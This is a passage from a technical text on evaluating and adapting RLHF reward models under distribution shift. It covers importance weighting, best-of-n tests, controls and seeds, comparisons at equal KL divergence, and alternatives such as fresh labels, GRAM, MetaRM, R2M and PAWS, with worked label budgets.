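where c is the covariance of w × loss with w, divided by the variance of w. In the robot example c is about 0.4, so an average weight of 1.2 lowers the estimated error by 8 points. The standard error with 1,000 labels falls from 5.3 to 4.2 points. A hundred fresh labels from the target would give 4.6 points, almost the same precision, without relying on the weights.

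Deep embedded validation computes its weights from features, so it cannot detect the main failure of feature alignment. In the earlier example, a reward model learned "not a fruit" from lists with one vegetable, and its aligned features had the same distribution in both domains. A classifier cannot tell the domains apart by those features, so every weight is 1 and the estimated target error equals the source error. That estimate is close to zero, although the model ranks every target pair incorrectly.

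Researchers often avoid these problems by tuning on the target's test labels, which makes the comparison with an unadapted reward model unfair. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 65%, and each is scored on 100 test labels. If their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 74% on average. An unadapted model with the same true accuracy and only one setting will average 65%. Scoring all the settings on the same 100 pairs correlates their errors, which reduces the inflation but does not remove it.

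It is better to split the target labels, using one part to choose settings and the other for the final comparison. The unadapted model should get as many tuning attempts as the adapted one. Without target labels, engineers should fix the settings in advance and report results for a few neighbouring values, so readers can see whether the gain depends on one lucky choice.

### The test procedure

Engineers can run the comparison in five steps:

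1. Before training any policy, write down the settings, the judge and the rule for choosing which saved version of the policy to report.
2. Run a best-of-n test, and continue only if the adapted reward model selects better responses than the original.
3. Train policies on three reward models: the original, the adapted one, and a control that includes every change except the adaptation. Repeat with several random seeds.
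4. Save each policy at regular intervals, and measure its KL divergence from the same starting policy.
5. Compare the policies at equal divergence and at equal compute, using a judge that did not supply the training labels.

The best-of-n test takes little compute because it needs no policy training. Engineers sample, say, 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, take the response that each reward model scores highest, and ask the judge to compare the two only when they differ. The samples should come from the policy that the adaptation targets, because a reward model reweighted for a late version of the policy may have no advantage on the starting version's responses.

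The test also compares the reward models at equal divergence automatically. If no two responses tie, selecting the best of n produces a KL divergence of

log n − (n − 1)/n

whichever reward model does the selecting. For n = 16, that is 1.8. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, cite a proof that best-of-n selection gives the best possible win rate over the starting model for a given divergence, and they also note that a very large n can lower quality. It is worth repeating the selection for several values of n, since a score that falls as n grows is an early sign of overoptimization. Frick and colleagues drew such curves up to n = 32 and found that many reward models overoptimized on a coding test.

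Passing the best-of-n test is weaker evidence than failing it. Frick and colleagues consider best-of-n with 32 samples comparable to PPO in divergence, but the formula gives a divergence of only 2.5, while Ackermann and colleagues plot policy training on a divergence scale that runs to about 80. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, so the test cannot detect when a model's scores vary too little to train a policy efficiently.

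### Controls, seeds and equal divergence

An adaptation usually involves other changes, such as a retrained reward model, extra training steps or a new KL reference. The control run includes all of these changes.

| Adaptation | Control |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Retrain the reward model on the same schedule with every weight set to 1, and keep any resets and changes to the KL penalty |
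| Feature alignment | Train for the same number of steps with the alignment coefficient set to 0 |
| Augmentation | Replace the altered examples with repeats of the originals |
| Class-prior correction | Use one fixed threshold, equal to the average of the corrected thresholds |

The OCRM experiments lack the first of these controls. The control shows whether extra training alone explains the gain from augmentation, and whether tracking the success rate in the class-prior correction helps more than a stricter or looser threshold would.

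Results vary between reward models trained with different seeds and between policies trained on the same reward model. Suppose the standard deviations are 2.5 and 1.5 points, respectively. The average score of six policies trained on one reward model then has a standard error of 2.6 points, because all six share that model's peculiarities. Training one policy on each of six reward models reduces the standard error to 1.2 points. Engineers should therefore train a new reward model for each seed. They can remove more of the variation by giving all three runs of a seed the same starting policy and the same labelled comparisons.

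Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can give the wrong answer. Suppose that d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and that the true reward at d is d(2 − 0.2d) for both reward models, so neither is better at any distance. The adapted model's scores have a wider spread, and its policy moves twice as fast. When the original model's policy reaches d = 2, its true reward is 3.2, while the adapted model's policy is at d = 4 with 4.8, so the adaptation appears to have helped. If training continues until the original's policy reaches d = 5, its true reward is 5, while the adapted model's policy is at d = 10 with 0, so the adaptation appears to have done great harm. Plotting true reward against divergence would show a single curve for both.

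For methods that change the KL reference during training, engineers still have to measure divergence from the starting policy, or the adapted policy will appear to have moved less than it did.

It is also useful to report results at equal compute, since a reward model that needs twice the training time may not be worth using. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models usually let the policy reach a given true reward at a lower divergence, while those with a wide spread of scores improved the policy faster. Which reward model looks better can therefore depend on whether policies are compared at equal divergence or equal compute. If adaptation takes extra compute, the original reward model should get the same amount, for instance to tune its KL coefficient.

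Choosing which saved policy to report is another form of tuning. Malik and colleagues report the best saved policy for each reward model. This is reasonable for comparing peak quality, but it hides any later decline. If the choice is based on the judge's final scores, it also makes noisy runs look better than they are. To avoid this, engineers can choose the policy using half of the prompts and report its score on the other half.

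### Counting successes on robots

In many robot tasks, a person can see whether the robot succeeded, for example whether it closed a drawer, so the true success rate can be estimated without a learned judge. But a precise estimate takes many trials. If two policies succeed 60% and 75% of the time, each needs about 76 trials for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, and about 150 for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 20 trials each, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, as large as the difference itself.

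Evaluators should define success in advance as a physical measurement, such as a gap of less than 5 mm, and should not know which policy is running. Alternating the policies keeps changes during the day, such as a loosening gripper or fading light, from favoring one of them. Starting both policies from the same object positions reduces noise. Trials should take place in the new scene, with some in the old one to check that the adaptation did not hurt performance there.

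A success count alone can miss a bad side effect, such as the wrong-drawer openings in the drawer experiment described earlier. It helps to also record what happened in each failure and whether the learned detector classified each trial as a success. The detector's classifications show whether the policy improved because the detector got better or for some other reason. If the adapted detector accepts as many failures as before, the improvement probably came from the extra training.

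If training several policies on a physical robot is too expensive, engineers can run the seeds and controls in a simulator, which records true success, and test only the original and adapted policies on the real robot. If a policy's action probabilities are known, they can estimate the divergence by summing the log ratios along each attempt and averaging over attempts. Otherwise, they can compare policies after the same number of attempts.

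### When the judge shares the reward model's errors

If the gold model that judges the policies also supplied the training labels, the reward model has learned to reproduce the gold model's errors. Suppose the gold model gives 0.5 points for every extra 100 words, regardless of quality. If a policy learns to write responses that are 200 words longer but no better, it gains a full point, and the gold model predicts that the new responses win 73% of comparisons with the old ones.

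Judging the policy with the gold model that supplied the labels can show whether an adaptation recovers that model's preferences after the policy has moved. This is a fair test of a correction for covariate shift, but it does not show that people would prefer the result. Using a different gold model does not remove this limitation if that model both labels and judges, as GPT-4.1 nano did in one of the OCRM checks. A judge from a different model family, trained on different preference data, is a better choice, although it may still share common biases such as a preference for longer responses.

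The most reliable check is a small set of human comparisons between the adapted and control policies, with the order randomized and the policies' identities hidden. With 200 comparisons, the win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to show that a gold model's 73% win rate is wrong when people have no preference. Confirming smaller gains takes more comparisons. The best gain in the study by Frick and colleagues would need about 340 to be two standard errors above an even split.

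## Adaptation compared with simpler remedies

An adaptation method is worth using only if it beats simpler remedies given the same data and effort. Engineers could instead tune ordinary training more carefully, start from a stronger pretrained model, keep the policy close to labelled behaviour, or pay for a few hundred new judgements.

### The record outside reward models

Most of the careful comparisons come from image classification and are several years old. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied how well models trained on several domains work on one they have never seen. Its testbed, DomainBed, has seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. When carefully implemented, ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss over all the labelled examples, performed at the state of the art on every dataset. Gulrajani and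 Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

Later papers used the same testbed but did not always choose models the same way. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) trains on all domains but one, tests on the remaining one, and chooses the final model by its accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) tries 20 random settings for each target domain and omits some recent methods from its comparison, partly because they did not report scores for settings chosen on the test domain. Choosing settings on the test domain requires labels from that domain, which engineers who need adaptation usually lack.

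*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation for the weak results of specialized methods. These methods add a penalty to the training loss, and minimizing the two together can leave the training loss higher than necessary, which hurts accuracy on both old and new domains. The paper proposes minimizing the penalty only among models that already have the lowest training loss. A reward model can have the same problem when the alignment coefficient is too high.

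DomainBed gives the methods no target inputs, so its setting is harder than adaptation. WILDS, a benchmark of realistic shifts, came closer to adaptation in 2021, when its developers added unlabelled data to eight of its ten datasets. They tried domain-invariant training, self-training and self-supervised pre-training, and reported limited success.

Neither benchmark tests learned rewards or settles what happens with current pretrained models. The 2026 study described earlier, of reward models trained on a weaker model's labels, suggests the same conclusion.

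### Pretrained models that transfer anyway

The simplest remedy is to use the reward model on the target without adapting it. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues reported in 2024 that a reward model trained on preferences in one language could align a policy in another. People preferred the resulting policies to unaligned ones in up to about 70% of comparisons, and a reward model from a different language sometimes did better than one from the same language. Adaptation also had little room to improve results in DIAL's language test, because a reward model trained with only English labels was already within 4 points of one trained on target-language labels.

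If this transfer is too weak, more pre-training may help. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, trained a reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the letter of the better one. It learns in two stages:

1. The model learns to write both responses from the prompt. This stage needs pairs of responses but no preference labels.
2. The model learns to predict the preferred response from labelled comparisons.

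The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a 10% chance of being wrong. This adds 0.1 times the score difference to the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss on a pair is then smallest at a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the domain by varying the first-stage data and then fine-tuning on 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries.

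| Unlabelled data in the first stage | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs, including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

Pre-training on unrelated responses added about 11 points, and matching the domain added another 7. The method in the bottom row uses unlabelled target responses, as feature alignment does, but it needs no critic and doesn't assume that the two domains should look alike. It isn't a method for engineers with no target labels, though, since every row used 5,000 of them. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly here. In the DIAL experiments, simpler text-generation and next-word losses did worse than alignment on three of the four transfers.

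GRAM also did well on RewardBench, which its training data did not come from. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 85.1%, compared with 80.0% for a model of the same type without the first stage or smoothing, and 74.1% for an ordinary preference model. On held-out comparisons from the training source, the three scored 70.4%, 66.8% and 69.3%, so accuracy there would have ranked the two simpler models in the wrong order for RewardBench.

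### Retraining on the policy's own responses

Unlabelled responses from the current policy can also change how the reward model learns from the old comparisons. MetaRM, the method of Dou and colleagues, measures how strongly the reward model separates several responses to one prompt by averaging σ(|score difference|) over pairs of responses. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Take a trial step that increases this separation on the current policy's responses.
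2. At the trial parameters, compute the gradient of the ordinary preference loss on the old comparisons.
3. Apply that gradient to the parameters from before the trial step.

To a first approximation, this method adds a term to the preference loss. The term is low when spreading out the new responses' scores also lowers the loss on the old comparisons, so the reward model learns most from the old comparisons that help it distinguish the new responses. The spread of the scores doesn't depend on which response is better, so any information about quality still has to come from the old labels.

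Dou and colleagues alternated this training with policy optimization on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table gives the percentage of 100 test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the starting one (ties count for neither policy).

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 64 | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 39 | 62 | 73 | 67 | – |
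| Summaries | 51 | 55 | 67 | 78 | 72 |

Each drop after the peak is about one standard error, but it occurs in all three tasks, and human judges also found that the summaries and dialogues got worse in the last round. The best round also beat ordinary PPO, by 62 wins to 31 on summaries. However, that result compares the best of several training rounds, picked afterwards, with a single PPO run. A fairer control would retrain the reward model just as often without the trial step.

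*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) introduces RLP, which retrains the reward model on policy samples as well as the human comparisons. One version makes two variants of each response that keep its meaning and trains the model to represent them alike, so it relies on the same kind of invariance assumption as data augmentation. The other version generates synthetic preferences between the policy's responses, and these carry the same risk as SURF's pseudo-labels.

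### Showing the reward model the policy's internal state

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give the reward model a new input instead of new labels. Their method, R2M, is based on the observation that the policy's deep hidden states (the vectors it computes while processing a response) are more similar for two responses with the same preference label than for two with different labels.

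R2M takes the policy's last-layer states for a response and uses attention to combine them with the vector from which the reward model computes its score. The policy's states get little weight at first and more as training continues. After every policy update, R2M retrains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer, which adds little overhead to training.

Each training pair for this step consists of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in a group, labelled by the reward model's own scores. A second loss, weighted at 0.3, favours groups in which one response scores well above the others. Neither loss uses human judgements of the new responses. If a response scores highest because of an error in the reward model, both losses reinforce that error.

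The results are still good. Huang and colleagues trained policies with RLOO and compared several versions. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and on Reddit summaries for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no reinforcement learning | 22.6% | 42.3% |
| Fixed reward model | 30.2% | 75.3% |
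| Scoring layer retrained, without the policy's states | 31.8% | 66.9% |
| Policy's states added, without retraining | 27.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 38.2% | 81.6% |

The third row is the kind of control OCRM lacked. In it, retraining on the model's own judgments helps little on AlpacaEval 2 and hurts on summaries, so the policy's states seem to account for most of the gain. Replacing those states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate to 26.4%. With the Llama policy, adaptation also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human-preference data from 72.3% to 78.6%.

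Some of the gain may come from faster training. R2M widens the gap between the best and worst responses, and Huang and colleagues report that its policies moved further from the starting policy. Comparing policies at equal divergence from that policy would show whether R2M has any advantage beyond faster training.

### Keeping the policy on labelled behaviour

Engineers can sometimes avoid a shift by using the reward model only on the kind of input it learned from. In robot learning, people compare segments of behaviour, and the model learns to rank whole segments by adding up its scores for single steps. Policy training then usually uses the single-step scores. If a two-step segment should total 3, the model can score the steps 1 and 2 or 3 and 0. Both fit the label equally well, but the policy learns different things from them.

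Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, therefore update the policy with whole segments. They train the policy to imitate the labelled segments, with each segment weighted by

w = e^(segment score / λ).

A small λ concentrates training on a few excellent segments, while a large one makes the policy imitate all segments about equally. λ is chosen to give a target effective sample size, which is 10% of the data for the manipulation tasks. These weights reflect how good a segment is and don't correct for a distribution shift, but they have the same variance problem as importance weights.

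The experiments cover ten simulated manipulation tasks with ten seeds each. The preferences came from an expert policy. The table gives average success rates, and the PAWS figures are for the better of two network types.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all segments equally | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Best rival preference method | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| Same model, updates on single steps | 44% | 67% |
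| PAWS | 51.6% | 78.3% |

Removing the mismatch added about 11 points with 500 comparisons, but with 50, PAWS was barely ahead of the best competing method. When Taranovic and colleagues trained the scores on 64-step segments but updated the policy on 8-step segments, success fell from 78.2% to 64.3%. They also collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two tasks. PAWS reached 86.0% on opening a door, compared with 76.9% for the best competing method, and the two were about equal on pressing a button.

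PAWS suits data in which quality persists over time, such as recordings of a robot controlled by operators of different skill. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step weights would probably do better if quality varied randomly from one action to the next. The policy also stays close to recorded behaviour, so this form of PAWS cannot find a solution that no segment contains.

### New labels near the current policy

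Collecting new judgements as the policy changes is an old remedy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a version in which people keep labelling samples during policy training and engineers periodically retrain the reward model.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, provide a bound that helps explain why the location of the labels matters. For rewards between 0 and 1, the average learned reward on the policy's responses differs from the average true reward by at most

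C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution),

where C is the square root of the average squared density ratio. It is 1 when the policy still produces the labelled distribution. In the robot example the average squared ratio is 7.57, so C is 2.75. An error of 0.1 on the labelled states then allows an average error of up to 0.275 on the states that the policy visits. The bound covers reward models trained without any weights.

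Engineers can lower the bound by reducing the error or C. If a fifth of the robot labels came from the current policy instead of the old one, C would fall by 41%, to 1.62. To get the same improvement from old-policy labels alone, engineers would need about 2.9 times as many, if the squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels. The comparison also assumes that the mixed data is as easy to fit as the old data, which may be optimistic because edge states are hard to judge.

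Tang and colleagues do not derive a rule for how many preference labels to collect or where to collect them. Their error term compares the learned reward with the true reward, which pairwise labels don't reveal. The bound also describes a worst case, in which the errors are largest exactly where the policy goes most often. It suggests where more labels would help, but not how many to collect.

Fresh labels can also help little when both responses in a pair come from one policy and are about equally good, as happened for Razin and colleagues. Pukdee and colleagues study a way to get more from each label. The policy generates N responses, a judge picks the best, and that response is paired with one of the others at random. With a reward model as the judge, 2,048 such pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs.

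The method saves human effort only if a person can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as with images. Pukdee and colleagues say that a tournament can find the best of N with at most log₂ N comparisons, but a tournament among 16 takes 15 comparisons over four rounds. For 2,048 pairs that is 30,720 comparisons, far more than 8,192. For long answers, ordinary pairs would probably take less effort.

### A worked label budget

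Suppose engineers have 1,000 old labels and can collect 300 fresh ones from the current policy. The effective sample size measures each set by the number of fresh labels it is equivalent to. The table uses the same three groups of robot states as before. In the pooled rows, the weights compare the policy's states with those in the combined set of old and fresh labels.

| Data | Worth in fresh labels |
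|---|---|
| 1,000 old labels of single states, reweighted | 132 |
| 1,000 old comparisons, reweighted | 17 |
| 300 fresh labels or comparisons | 300 |
| 1,000 old and 300 fresh labels of single states, pooled | 542 |
| 1,000 old and 300 fresh comparisons, pooled | 420 |

The 300 fresh labels beat the 1,000 old ones for both single-state labels and comparisons. If an expert takes three minutes per judgement, reweighting saves about six and a half hours of judging for the old single-state labels and less than one hour for the old comparisons. Building and checking the weights could easily take longer.

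Pooling the old and fresh comparisons is better than using either set alone. The old comparisons have an effective sample size of 17 on their own, but they add 120 to that of the fresh ones. They add more when pooled because the fresh comparisons supply the edge states that the old set lacks, which reduces the largest weight from 144 to about 4. Engineers who can afford any fresh labels should therefore keep the old comparisons.

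These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The weights are correct.
- The old judgements still hold, and the fresh ones are equally reliable.
- Losses vary about equally in every group. In the success-detector example from the previous section, where errors were most common at the edge, 1,000 old labels were worth only about 75 fresh ones.
- The reward model can't fit all the data at once. If it can, the old labels may teach it more than 132 fresh ones would, with or without weights.

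The last assumption favours the old labels and is the hardest to check. A more precise estimate of the loss also does not necessarily produce a more accurate model after training. GRAM's results suggest that a good starting model greatly reduces the number of new labels needed. After learning from 400,000 general comparisons, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy with only 3,000 labelled summaries, while a model trained on 92,000 reached 77.8%.

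For a fixed target, the break-even point is the number of old labels divided by the average squared weight. Reweighting is better when the engineers can collect fewer new labels than that. This happens when the old dataset is very large, when only scarce experts can judge the task, or when privacy rules keep people from seeing the new inputs. Reweighting is most attractive when the language model's probabilities were stored, because the ratios are then exact. If the average squared weight is close to 1, the old labels work nearly as well without weights.

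Fresh labels are the better choice when the shift is large, when the density ratios have to be estimated from images, or when the judges' standards may have changed. For a policy in training, however, the labeling cost recurs at each retraining point. Collecting 300 labels at each of five points adds up to 1,500, though earlier batches remain partly useful. Reweighting at those points requires no new labels, but it becomes less useful as the policy moves away from the responses that people judged.
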